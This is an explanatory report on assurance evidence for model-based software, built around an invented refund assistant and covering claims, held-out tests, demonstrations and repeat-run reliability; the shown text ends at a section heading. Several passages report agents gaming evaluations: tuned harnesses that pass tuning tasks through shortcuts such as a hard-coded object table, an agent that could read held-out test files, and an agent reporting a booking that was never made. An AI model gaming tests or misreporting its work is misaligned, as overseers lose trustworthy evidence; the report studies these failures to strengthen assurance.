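# Assurance evidence for software built on machine-learned models: what a successful demonstration shows and what justifies continued trust

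## What is being trusted, and the terms needed to discuss it

Assurance is the branch of engineering that deals with what justifies confidence that a system will do its job, within stated limits, without causing unacceptable harm. Builders of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices have practised it for decades, but its application to software that contains a machine-learned model is newer. People who did not build such software, such as buyers, managers or hospital safety officers, often have to decide whether to rely on it.

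A machine-learned model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a computer sets by working through examples in a process called training. A language model, which takes in text and produces text, is one kind. A classifier, which sorts inputs such as X-ray images into categories, is another. In this report, "model" always means a machine-learned model, although engineers also use the word for a design diagram and use "model-based development" for generating program code from such diagrams. A model-based application here is software whose behaviour depends on a machine-learned model. It includes the model and the code, instructions, data and tools around it.

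### The refund assistant

In an invented example, a retailer is considering a refund assistant, an application that uses a language model and would handle 10,000 refund requests a month. At a sales meeting, the supplier ran it on 20 prepared cases, and it handled all 20 correctly. The retailer must decide whether to let the assistant pay refunds without a person checking. Its condition is that fewer than 1 request in 1,000 ends in a wrong payment over the next three months. A payment is wrong if it goes to the wrong person, is for the wrong amount, or covers a purchase that the refund rules exclude.

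With 30,000 requests in three months, the limit allows about 30 wrong payments, or 10 a month. The retailer has accepted that some will happen, but it wants a reason to believe there will not be more than the limit allows.

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. Ordinary program code receives the message, looks up the order, fetches the refund rules on damaged goods, and combines these with a page of standing instructions. It sends the combined text to the model, which runs on another company's computers. The model returns text that might be a question for the customer or a call, in a fixed format, to the payment function with an order number and an amount. If it is a call, the code runs the function and sends the result back to the model. The loop continues until the case closes. Software in which a model's output determines the next action is called an agent.

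### The parts that shape its behaviour

Any of the parts in that loop can cause a wrong payment.

| Part | In the refund assistant | One way to a wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model that another company runs | It returns an approval for a purchase that the rules exclude |
| Instructions | The standing text that goes with every request | The text omits an exception, such as sale items |
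| Retrieved data | Order records and passages of the refund rules | The order record is out of date |
| Tools | Functions that look up orders and send payments | The payment function accepts more than the purchase price |
| Memory | Notes from earlier conversations with a customer | A note about a mistaken refund serves as a precedent |
| Surrounding code | The program that passes text and results between the parts | After a lost connection it sends the same payment twice |
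| People | Customers, and the staff who edit the rules and take difficult cases | A customer lies about the damage |

Only the top row concerns the model. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) lists similar parts for agents in military headquarters and distinguishes three levels: the model, the agent (the model with its memory, tools and control code), and the deployed system, which adds the people and the organisation. European law also distinguishes models from systems. The recitals of the EU AI Act call models essential components of AI systems that "do not constitute AI systems on their own". The European Commission explains that an agent will typically count as a system, because it contains a model and usually has some form of interface.

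The code around a model can substantially change its score on a benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules the software has to work out by playing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official test code, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them, the same model scored 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also found a gap when it tested a later model. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard code and 98.6% with code that used OpenAI's own features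 for managing long records.

The effect seen in puzzle games may not be the same size for refunds. Still, a published score measures a model together with whatever code the testers put around it, so the retailer cannot assume that the model's reputation applies to the assistant. The retailer needs to know about the configuration, which is the exact combination of model version, instructions, tools, data sources, settings and stored memory that someone tested or that is now in use.

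The retailer proposes to take people out of the system, at least at the point of payment. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had agents in production or pilot use, and a survey of practitioners covering 86 deployed systems. In the interviews, the agent often suggested an action that an expert then had to approve. Systems that faced outside customers had especially tight limits, including compulsory human approval at critical steps. Practice may have loosened since the study ended in November 2025. But a good record under human review reflects the combined performance of the agent and its reviewers. Unless someone counted the errors the reviewers caught, it is weak evidence of how the agent would perform alone.

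### How it differs from conventional software

In conventional software a programmer writes the rule. If the retailer refuses refunds once the return period has ended, a line of code compares two dates, and a reviewer can find and check that line. A model contains no such line. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) explains that the training data encode the requirements developers want the model to meet, so any argument for relying on the model has to consider the data. That advice suits a developer who collects pictures of British road signs to train a sign recogniser. But the retailer did not choose the examples used to train its language model and cannot inspect them, and whoever chose them was not thinking of its refund rules.

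Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed were in a similar position. Seventeen of the 20 used closed-source models, whose inner values the provider does not release, and 14 used their models without further training. Such a provider can also change the model while the application is in service. An outsider can do little more than supply inputs and observe the outputs. Richard and colleagues point out that even the developers of the most advanced models rely mainly on this method, because they cannot interpret their models' internal mechanisms.

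Judging an agent by its outputs is difficult partly because one output is not a good guide to the next. Testers of conventional code can run fewer tests by sorting inputs into classes that the code should treat alike, then testing one input from each class and a few at the edges. With an agent, two requests that look alike to a tester may set off different sequences of steps. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written for the US Department of Defense, add that small changes in input can produce very different outputs, and that typically no formal theory guarantees a modern model's behaviour. So a correct refund for a broken kettle is weaker evidence that the agent will handle a broken toaster correctly than it would be with conventional code. It doesn't even prove that the agent would handle the same kettle request correctly again,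 since identical requests can get different replies on different runs.

The specification, meaning the written statement of what the software should do, is also often incomplete. "Refund damaged goods" does not settle whether to refund a customer who dropped the kettle or sent a photograph of a different one. A clerk fills such gaps with judgement, and language models appeal partly because they produce plausible replies there too. But where no rule exists, a tester has no standard for marking the reply. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the company that makes the Claude models, warns that two engineers can read the same specification and interpret differently how the software should handle unusual cases. It recommends writing tests early, because the team must then decide what counts as a pass.

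For an agent, the specification also has to cover the steps the agent takes to reach a result. An assistant that pays customers before checking their identity may pay the right person this time, but it will sooner or later pay a thief. A tester who looks only at results will miss this fault. An agent with memory can also behave differently next week because of notes it has stored, even if nobody has edited anything.

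Some of these differences are matters of degree, since conventional software also has gaps in its specifications and depends on other companies' services. Much of the refund assistant is itself conventional. For example, a programmer can find out whether the payment function accepts more than the purchase price. The difficulty lies in the model and in anything that acts on the model's output without checking it.

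### Claim, evidence and argument

A claim is a statement of what must hold for the application to be acceptable, for a named use, configuration and period. It is needed because nobody can test whether the assistant "works". The retailer's claim is that the configuration the supplier is going to install will have a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 over the next three months under this shop's operating conditions. Operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools, rules and surroundings that the claim covers. A request is one occasion on which the application must act. The failure rate is the probability that a request ends in the kind of failure named in the claim, here a wrong payment.

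According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots, a claim should also identify the mix of tasks, who holds authority over what, and the criteria for acceptable risk. Authority matters to the retailer, which has not yet said how large a payment the assistant may make. Under its current claim, a trivial overpayment counts the same as a ruinous one.

The claim is also milder than it may sound, because the retailer is asking for few failures per request, not for none. Pan and colleagues use an older engineering definition of reliability, the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. The assistant would score close to zero on that measure, since at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 it would practically never go three months without a wrong payment.

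Evidence is any observation of the application that bears on the claim. The 20 cases at the sales meeting are a kind of evidence called a demonstration, meaning one or more observed runs in which the application did what was wanted under known conditions. In its guidance for systems engineers, NASA describes a demonstration as a basic confirmation that the product can do something, without the detailed data-gathering of a test. One of NASA's examples is a test pilot taking an aircraft once to the limit of its performance, which would not normally be expected of an ordinary pilot. A supplier's engineer running cases that the supplier prepared is in a somewhat similar position.

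What the observers looked at also matters. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may write "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no booking. For the retailer, the outcome is in the payment records. The same guide sketches a test for a refund agent. Among other things, the test checks that the agent called the identity check, paid no more than 100, sent a confirmation and left the refund marked as processed. These checks suit a refund that should go through. The retailer's claim depends largely on requests that should fail, and the retailer would learn little from a test set with too few of them. Anthropic advises testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not.

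The argument is the reasoning that explains why the evidence supports the claim. The retailer has a claim about 30,000 future requests and evidence about 20 past ones, but no argument yet connecting them. Richard and colleagues observe that test evidence always comes from a particular system, under particular conditions, at particular sampled points and with particular measures, and that it supports a claim about the system in use only so far as each of these matches reality. For the retailer, that depends on whether the supplier will install the configuration used at the meeting, whether real customers write the way the prepared ones did, and whether anyone checked the payment records or only the screen. The researchers think assurance for agents is weakest at the step from test results to claims, which may go unexamined even when both are in good order.

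An assurance case is a documented structure of claims, evidence and argument that someone other than the builder can challenge. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) quotes the standard for Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing such cases as diagrams, which requires a reasoned argument that a system will operate as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence in a system "while operating within its defined scope", and they refer to avoiding unacceptable risk because no system is free of risk. Under either definition, a case that another retailer has accepted for the same product does not automatically transfer.

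### Verification and validation

Verification means checking whether a product meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it serves its purpose in use. NASA phrases these as two questions, "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?"

An assistant that refused every request would never make a wrong payment, so it would pass verification against the retailer's claim. Validation with real customers would quickly show that it was useless as a refund service. The retailer therefore needs a second claim about valid refund requests that the assistant refuses.

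A system can also fail a test and still serve its purpose. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a simulated flight-booking task. The model failed the test as written but, in Anthropic's judgement, gave the customer a better solution than the one the test expected. An airline might view the loophole differently. Validation depends on whose purpose counts, and the customer and the retailer will not always agree on what a refund assistant should do.

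The terminology is not settled. NIST, the US standards institute, has asked for comments on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification for AI. Ashmore and colleagues note that machine-learning developers use "model validation" to mean the repeated measurements they make during training in order to adjust the training, whereas in software engineering validation is an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. A supplier that calls its model "validated" may mean only that its own developers measured it during training.

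## How assurance questions differ from building questions

Developers who measure a model to adjust its training are still building it. An assessor may run the same test for a different purpose. The builder of the refund assistant wants to know how to make it work and what to fix next. The assessor wants to know what must be true before the retailer can rely on it, how that could turn out to be false, and why results from the test conditions should apply in the shop.

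| What happens | The builder asks | The assessor asks |
|---|---|---|
| A test case fails | Which part caused it, and how can we repair it? | How many other requests would fail the same way? |
| Every test case passes | What should we add next? | Would these cases have exposed a fault if there was one? |
| A customer's message confuses the assistant | Can we make it cope with such messages? | How often do such messages arrive, and did the tests include them? |
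| The provider offers a newer model | Does it do better on our cases? | Which earlier results still apply? |

Building and assurance call for different test cases. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method for assembling safety arguments about machine-learned components, advises people gathering data for the final check to look for realistic ways the model may fail, and describes this as a different mindset from creating a model. Data that represent normal driving will rarely include a car with its high beams on in fog, on an icy road, while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. A builder who wants good everyday performance can reasonably leave that scene out, but it belongs in the final check because the car may encounter it. A comparable case for the refund assistant might be a customer who bought two identical kettles, one of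 them in a sale, and returned one after moving house.

In practice, building and assurance overlap. In the defence framework by Kapusta and colleagues, early exploratory tests help developers find hazards and improve the design, and can also contribute evidence alongside later tests in realistic conditions. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a strategy paper from the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends building the software around its evaluations because these define acceptable behaviour. A supplier that works this way will probably build a better assistant, but passing the test cases is then weaker evidence because they shaped the product.

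### A test case after the repair

Suppose one test customer asks for a refund on a clearance kettle, and the assistant pays it even though the rules exclude clearance items. The builder finds that the assistant's standing instructions leave out sale items, adds a sentence about them and reruns the case, which now passes. The failure was useful to the builder because it led to a repair.

The assessor learns less from the pass. The new sentence may cover every sale item, or it may work only when the order record contains the word "clearance". The repaired case would pass either way, so it doesn't show which is true. AMLAS likewise warns that developers can always train a model that avoids one particular failure, but that model may still be prone to other failures of the same kind.

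*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied automatic tuning methods that leave the model alone and repeatedly edit its harness, meaning the instructions, tools, memory and control code around it. In each round, a second agent reads the records of earlier attempts and proposes edits that might raise the score. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model, benchmark and tuning method studied, the score on the tuning tasks rose by more than chance would explain.

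They then divided each gain into three parts. They measured overfitting, which is improvement that depends on peculiarities of the tuning tasks, by disabling the shortcuts they could find and recording how far the score fell. They measured the effect of extra computing by giving the original harness as much computing as the tuned one used. The remainder was the most that could be general improvement. For example, suppose tuning raises a score from 40 to 80. If the tuned harness scores 55 without its shortcuts, overfitting accounts for 25 points of the gain. If the original harness scores 45 with the extra computing, the computing accounts for 5 points, and at most 10 points are general improvement.

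On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain and extra computing explained 14%. In the most striking case, which involved simulated household chores, the tuned code for the smallest model grew from 66 lines to 503 and included a table of the likely locations of 47 objects. The code completed every tuning task without calling the model.

A human engineer repairing a refund assistant would probably not build such a table, and the chores were artificial enough to make one possible. The researchers found fewer shortcuts on tasks taken from real software projects. Yet in two of those settings, the tuned harness did worse than the original on new tasks, even though they had detected no overfitting. Finding no obvious shortcut is therefore weak evidence that a repair will work on new tasks.

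Repeated attempts can also inflate a score. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tuned agent harnesses on 89 command-line tasks. Tuning with the tasks' own tests as feedback raised the average success rate on a single attempt only from 67.6% to 69.7%. The untuned harness reached 82.0% when it tried each task five times and the researchers used the tests to pick a successful attempt. A live refund request has no such tests, and the assistant cannot send five payments and keep only the correct one. The retailer should therefore ask how many attempts lie behind any success rate the supplier quotes.

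### Tests the builder has not seen

The usual remedy is a held-out test, a test on cases that were not used to build the application. AMLAS requires three sets of data. Developers use the first to create the model and the second to compare candidates. They never see the third, the verification data, and they release a candidate for testing on it only when they consider it fit for use. If they could see this data, they would probably work on handling its particular cases instead of solving the general problem.

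When software does the tuning, a promise not to look at the final test cases may not be enough, since an agent with access to the files may read them. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that improve other agents, uses a controlled environment that keeps these cases inaccessible throughout the search and stores every version for later inspection.

More simply, the retailer could withhold from the supplier several hundred past refund requests that experienced staff have decided, and run them after the supplier declares the configuration final. Ding and colleagues point out that tuning tasks and held-out tasks from the same benchmark may be constructed the same way and therefore allow the same shortcuts. Using the retailer's own requests also avoids this problem. If the supplier wrote 400 cases and set 100 aside, those 100 would reflect the same assumptions about how customers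 write as the other 300.

A held-out set also loses value with use. If the assistant fails and the retailer hands over the failed cases, the supplier will repair the assistant against them, and they become development data. Even if the retailer shares only the score, the supplier can keep whichever changes raise it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that such repeated use can easily lead to overfitting to the held-out set, and presents an algorithm that allows many checks on one set while provably avoiding the problem.

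Replacing the whole set after every revision is safe but expensive. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the total number of cases needed for T successive versions as

n = T × ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the error that the tester will accept in each measured rate and δ is the accepted chance that any of the measurements misses by more than that. For an error of 2 percentage points and a 5% chance of a miss, one version needs about 4,600 cases and ten versions need about 75,000. The formula is cautious because it covers every possible failure rate. Even so, 2 percentage points is 20 times the retailer's whole limit of 1 in 1,000.

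Evidence suggests that reusing a test does less damage than the theory allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes an experiment in which other researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures on which developers had compared models for years. Scores generally fell on the new pictures, but the researchers found little or no overfitting from repeated use, and models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one. This is reassuring for someone choosing between two models, but the retailer's claim is about a failure rate, and a general fall in scores could make it false even if the ranking stayed the same. A supplier who reads the full record of each failed refund also learns far more about the test than a developer who receives only a total score.

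### Independence of the assessor

Unseen cases give limited protection if the person who writes them shares the builder's misunderstandings. Suppose the refund rules allow returns within 30 days of delivery, but the builder reads this as 30 days from the order. Both the instructions and the builder's list of correct answers will contain the mistake, so every test will pass. Someone who works out the test cases from the written rules, independently of the builder, might notice it. Ashmore and colleagues suggest that an independent review of the requirements may matter even more for machine learning than for conventional software, because machine learning development has no formal step that breaks the requirements into parts a reviewer can trace.

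AMLAS asks for more independence as the model becomes more critical. The test data for a medical model might come from hospitals that did not supply the training data, and the people who check it might belong to another team or organisation. For a tool that drafts polite replies, a colleague who did not write the instructions may be enough. The refund assistant would pay out money without anyone checking each payment, so the retailer should not rely only on the supplier's staff to test it.

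Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a procedure for outside assessors. It includes a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for everyone from managers to affected people, a scale for rating practice at each stage of the system's life, and a template for the report. In their terms, an audit examines results, usually after release, and looks for violations, while assurance also examines how people built the system and recommends improvements along the way.

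The researchers tried the procedure on a tool that labels business documents in a large private firm and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. The results were encouraging, but the researchers were testing a procedure they had designed themselves, and they call for larger and longer studies. They did not try to establish that better practice causes better results. A good rating might make the retailer more confident that the supplier had not overlooked something obvious, but it would not show how often the assistant pays the wrong person.

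An assessor who recommends improvements may have a stake in their success, since a later failure would reflect badly on the advice. Financial auditing has a related problem when firms sell other services to the companies they audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the companies that develop the most advanced models, recommends restricting such services, keeping public registers of conflicts of interest, and requiring a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it has audited.

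Money is only one source of bias. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says financial conflicts can be managed through disclosure and withdrawal from the assessment, but political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. The retailer's own staff also have a stake in the result, since the manager who promised savings has a reason to pass the assistant and the clerks whose work it would take over have a reason to fail it.

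Outsiders also depend on the builder for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. It cites work showing that many rigorous audits need more than inputs and outputs. An independent assessor who sees only the assistant's replies may therefore know less than a biased one who can see the payment records. The retailer should settle access in the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

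### The burden of proof

A builder can reasonably treat a feature as working until someone finds a fault in it. An assessor who did the same would pass any product that nobody had examined. In assurance, anyone who wants others to rely on the application has the burden of proof, and their claim remains unsupported until the evidence is good enough.

The assessor therefore needs a third finding besides "the claim holds" and "the claim is false". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends letting evaluators report insufficient evidence as a valid result, so that a company cannot obtain a pass by withholding information. If the supplier will not say which model version it plans to install, the assessor reports "insufficient evidence" without having to prove that the version is bad, and clerks continue to approve the payments.

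This rule has a drawback, because keeping the clerks also involves errors and costs. Kapusta and colleagues report that uncertainty about requirements and testing has slowed the US military's adoption of potentially useful AI systems. Their main remedy is to set clear, consistent requirements for what developers must show, so that developers don't learn the standard only at the end.

It also helps to measure how well the existing arrangement performs. An example in AMLAS compares a model that sorts patients with eye disease by urgency with eight specialists who judged the same cases. The model put 13 urgent cases in the routine group, while one of the specialists put 20 there. If the retailer's clerks currently make 3 wrong payments in every 1,000, a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires a large improvement, and delay has a cost that the retailer can estimate. If they make 1 in 5,000, the same limit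 allows more errors than the clerks make now. The retailer has not given the clerks' error rate, and it should find out before treating the limit as strict or lenient.

### The case for releasing early and repairing quickly

Many successful software teams would consider all this preparation excessive. They release a version to real users, watch what goes wrong and repair it within days. They have a good argument where errors do little harm and are easy to see and undo, because months of testing to prevent such errors would take more effort than it is worth. Ashmore and colleagues mention a smart camera that takes an occasional blurred photograph, which the owner deletes, and a translation service that chooses an odd word, which the reader barely notices.

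Use also provides evidence that preparation cannot. Customers send messages that no tester would invent, and these expose unknown gaps in the rules. Before release, a description of the operating conditions is partly guesswork, so even a careful test may cover the wrong conditions. Richard and colleagues, who support formal assurance cases for military agents, accept that some evidence can only come from service. Badagi and colleagues regard one passing evaluation as weak evidence and consistently good scores over weeks, across many kinds of input, as strong evidence. A team that delays release learns nothing from users, who go without software that might already be better than what they have.

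Whether the argument holds for a particular fault depends roughly on the harm it does before its repair:

harm before repair = requests per day × share that fail × days until repair × lasting cost of each failure

Releasing early works well when the last two quantities are small. Suppose a fault makes the refund assistant wrongly refuse 1 request in 200. At 10,000 requests a month, it affects fewer than two customers a day. They complain, staff trace the fault, and the supplier repairs it on the third day. About five people have received their money late, and the retailer has learned of a fault that its tests might have missed.

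Now suppose that a fault of the same frequency makes the assistant overpay customers. This fault may be just as easy to repair as the first, but few customers will report it. If the accounts department discovers it at the end of the quarter, the assistant will have made about 150 wrong payments, five times the number the retailer accepted. Because customers do report refusals, a team that learned only from complaints would gradually make the assistant more generous, and its complaint figures would improve. Badagi and colleagues list silent degradation among the main business risks of these systems, with thousands of interactions going slightly wrong before monitoring reveals it.

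Three months of use would also probably not reveal a fault that affects 1 request in 100,000, which would appear about once in ten months at this shop. Missing the fault matters little if it causes a small overpayment, but it matters a great deal if the assistant sends the same large payment hundreds of times, because the shop would then discover the fault only by suffering the loss. A rare fault may also become more frequent. Once a thief finds wording that triggers a payment, he can use it every day and share it with others.

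Repairing a system does not undo all the harm it has already caused. A new instruction does not recover money that a thief has withdrawn, and a better version of a medical program does not help the patient whom the old one misdiagnosed. Ashmore and colleagues use this to distinguish everyday applications from safety-critical ones, in which people can neither reverse a failure nor ignore it. The people harmed may also have had no say in the decision to learn from their cases.

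Badagi and colleagues warn that a change to the instructions that improves 90% of cases may make the other 10% worse. A supplier who edits the instructions every few days therefore needs to rerun the old cases after each edit, and any record of good service from before an edit describes a slightly different assistant.

The argument for early release therefore applies to only some of the assistant's functions. The retailer could let it ask customers for order numbers and photographs with little prior assurance, because mistakes there are visible and harmless. Letting it send money requires much more assurance. Even a team that prefers to learn from use must decide in advance how many failures, and what kind, would make it stop.

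### Writing the claim before looking at results

The first task in assurance is therefore to write down the claim before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the results tend to influence what counts as a failure. Suppose the assistant refunds a delivery charge in one of 20 test cases, and the rules are unclear about delivery charges. The supplier says that such charges were never part of the test. The retailer's manager, who wants to proceed, agrees, and the score is 20 out of 20. Neither person has lied, but a definition written beforehand would have settled whether the refund was a failure.

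The framework by Kapusta and colleagues puts this task in its preparatory phase, before the assessments that provide evidence for approval. Its top-level claim for every system is that, as long as people use the system within its stated scope, it will do its intended job "without introducing unacceptable risks" at any stage of its life. Because this claim could apply equally to a refund assistant and a military drone, it cannot settle whether either is acceptable. The framework does not set levels of performance or risk, so developers have to define narrower claims beneath the general one and establish how the people concerned will judge them.

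Narrow claims are easier to support than broad ones. Richard and colleagues examined 240 documented practices for testing military AI and concluded that the record does not support broad claims about the behaviour of whole agentic systems. They think narrower claims, such as that people can trust an agent in one clearly defined role and context, remain possible if testing methods mature.

A well-formed claim has eight fields.

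| Field | What it settles | For the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Use | What the application may do, and with what authority | Decide refund requests and send payments without a person checking |
| Configuration | Exactly which software the claim covers | The model version, instructions, tools, data sources and settings in a dated list |
| Operating conditions | Which users, inputs and surroundings | Customers of one online shop, writing in English, about 10,000 requests a month |
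| What counts as failure | How to mark a result | A payment to the wrong person, for the wrong amount or for an excluded purchase |
| Severity | How bad a failure may be | A limit on each wrong payment and on their total |
| Tolerated rate | How often failures may happen | Fewer than 1 request in 1,000 |
| Period | When the claim starts and ends | Three months |
| Events that end its validity | What cancels the claim early | A new model version, new refund rules or a new country |

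The definition of failure must be precise enough for two people to mark the same result the same way. AMLAS discusses a requirement that a car locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres. Because a person has width, the requirement is ambiguous until someone decides which point of the body to measure from, and AMLAS suggests the edge nearest the road. The retailer must likewise decide whether a refund that is wrong by one penny counts as a failure, and whether two payments for one order count as one failure or two.

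The retailer's original claim does not specify severity. It permits about 10 wrong payments a month. At that rate, the shop loses £150 if each payment is £15 too high, but £15,000 if each sends £1,500 to a stranger. Kapusta and colleagues use a military standard's definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harmful event with its severity. A tolerated failure rate limits only the probability.

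A poor claim for the refund assistant might be:

> The assistant processes refunds safely and with 99.9% accuracy.

The sentence does not specify which version of the assistant the figure covers, which customers, or for how long, so the figure is less exact than it looks. "Accuracy" might refer to payments, to all decisions or to the wording of replies. Even if the assistant wrongly paid £5,000 to a thief, the supplier could still say the claim was true.

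A better one would be:

> From 1 March to 31 May, the refund assistant will decide and pay refunds without a person checking. It will run in the configuration listed on 20 February, with its memory of earlier conversations switched off. It will serve customers of the UK online shop who write in English, at about 10,000 requests a month. Fewer than 1 request in 1,000 will end in a wrong payment, which means a payment to the wrong person, for the wrong amount (by £1 or more) or for a purchase that the refund rules of 1 February exclude. The payment records will be the final evidence of what the assistant paid. Wrong payments will total no more than £200 for any one request and less than £1,500 overall. The claim ends early if anyone changes the configuration or the refund rules, if the shop opens in another country, or if either money limit is broken.

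The dates exclude the returns that follow Christmas, when customers may send back gifts they did not buy themselves. The claim has a clause about memory because, with memory on, the assistant would change its own configuration whenever it saved a note. The claim would then stop applying on the first day unless it stated which notes were acceptable.

This claim may well be false, but the retailer can find out, because a single wrong payment of £250 would refute it. Judging the rate is harder, because the number of failures in any sample varies by chance. The companion claim about wrongly refused requests needs its own eight fields.

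The retailer may later discover that its claim left something out, such as customers who pay with gift cards. It can then revise the claim, but it should keep the old wording, record the date and reason for the revision, and test the new version on cases other than those that prompted the revision.

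## What a successful demonstration shows

The retailer can now compare its written claim with what it saw at the sales meeting, where the assistant handled 20 prepared cases correctly. Suppose one of them was a refund for a broken kettle. If the payment record confirms that the right customer received the right amount, the run proves that this configuration can do this task under these conditions. One successful run is enough to remove any doubt the retailer had about whether the model could find the rule on damaged goods and whether the payment function would accept the model's calls.

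A successful demonstration therefore shows that the assistant can refund a broken kettle. It is weak evidence for the retailer's claim, which is about how often the assistant fails, because an assistant that succeeds on half its attempts could have produced the same run as one that always succeeds. Demonstrations are much stronger evidence of weaknesses. If a tester once persuades the assistant to pay £300 for an order that never existed, the retailer knows that this configuration can make such a payment, even if it then handles a thousand refunds correctly.

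Turning a good demonstration into a dependable product can take years. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, gave an example in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In about 2014 he rode around Palo Alto in a Waymo car, and the drive was perfect. He thought the product was very close, but it still took a long time. He calls the work in between a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Each nine takes about as much work as the one before, and he guesses that his team got through two or three in five years. This is a rule of thumb from memory, and he thinks the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failures have serious consequences. The retailer's limit of 1 wrong payment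 in 1,000 requires three nines.

### Chosen cases and discarded attempts

Karpathy is less impressed by a prepared demonstration than by one he can interact with. The supplier chose all 20 cases for the sales meeting. An engineer who wanted the meeting to go smoothly would naturally pick customers who write clearly, attach a usable photograph and have only one order on record.

Suppose the assistant handles 80% of the shop's real requests correctly. If the retailer drew 20 requests at random from its own records, the assistant would get all 20 right only about 1 time in 87. If the supplier instead chose 20 requests it knew the assistant could handle, the assistant would get all 20 right at nearly every demonstration. A perfect score looks the same either way, so the retailer cannot interpret it without knowing how the requests were chosen.

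It also needs to know about attempts that the audience did not see. Suppose the assistant handles each of the 20 cases correctly on 70% of attempts. It would get all 20 right in about one of every 1,250 live runs. If an engineer instead records each case up to five times and keeps a good take, the chance of a video showing 20 successes is 95%. The engineer can discard attempts without intending to deceive anyone, for example by restarting a run because the connection seemed slow.

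The supplier controlled the conditions as well. The order records were probably complete, the payment system was probably a test version that never loses a connection, and the employee who played the customer knew which phrases worked. A live demonstration with the supplier's employee typing does not test how the software handles a real customer, who may write "want to send this back, its cracked" and mention the order number three messages later.

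### Whether a repeat would succeed

The next run may end differently even with the same case, wording and configuration. Richard and colleagues explain that this problem is worse for agents than for single replies because each step an agent takes affects the next, so a small early difference can change both the later steps and the result. They add that averages over a set of tests can hide instability on individual cases.

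Two agents with the same average accuracy can differ in how consistently they succeed. Suppose an erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at any task, while a steady agent always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. If each attempts a randomly chosen task eight times, the erratic agent has a 0.9⁸, or 0.43, chance of succeeding every time, and the steady agent has a 0.90 chance.

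Three measures distinguish these agents. In each formula, p is the probability of success on one task and k is the number of independent attempts. The tester averages the result over all tasks.

- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds: 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed: pᵏ
- Outcome consistency is the degree to which repeated attempts give the same result: (2p − 1)²

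| Measure | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | more than 0.999 | 0.90 |
| pass^8 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The erratic agent scores higher on pass@8 and much lower on pass^8. Pass@8 is the useful measure for a programmer who can test eight versions of some code and keep one that works. The retailer cannot take back bad payments, so pass^8 fits its needs better. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends reporting this kind of all-attempts figure because average accuracy measures only what a system can do.

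Outcome consistency is 1 if every attempt at a task gives the same result and 0 if half succeed and half fail. An assistant that handles the same request correctly on three of five attempts scores 0.04. One that fails every time scores 1, so the score means little without the accuracy.

Most customers will ask for a given refund only once, so over three months an erratic assistant and a steady one with the same average failure rate would make about the same number of wrong payments. But the steady assistant fails on the same requests each time. If staff can work out what those requests have in common, they can send such requests to a clerk. The erratic assistant may fail in the shop on the same request it handled correctly at the meeting.

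Dishonest customers can also repeat a request. If an erratic assistant wrongly approves an excluded purchase on 1 attempt in 100, a customer who asks ten times has about a 10% chance of a payment, and one who asks 70 times has about an even chance. A steady assistant gives the same answer every time, so repeating a refused request doesn't help, but a dishonest customer who finds a request that works can keep using it.

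### Experiments with repeated runs

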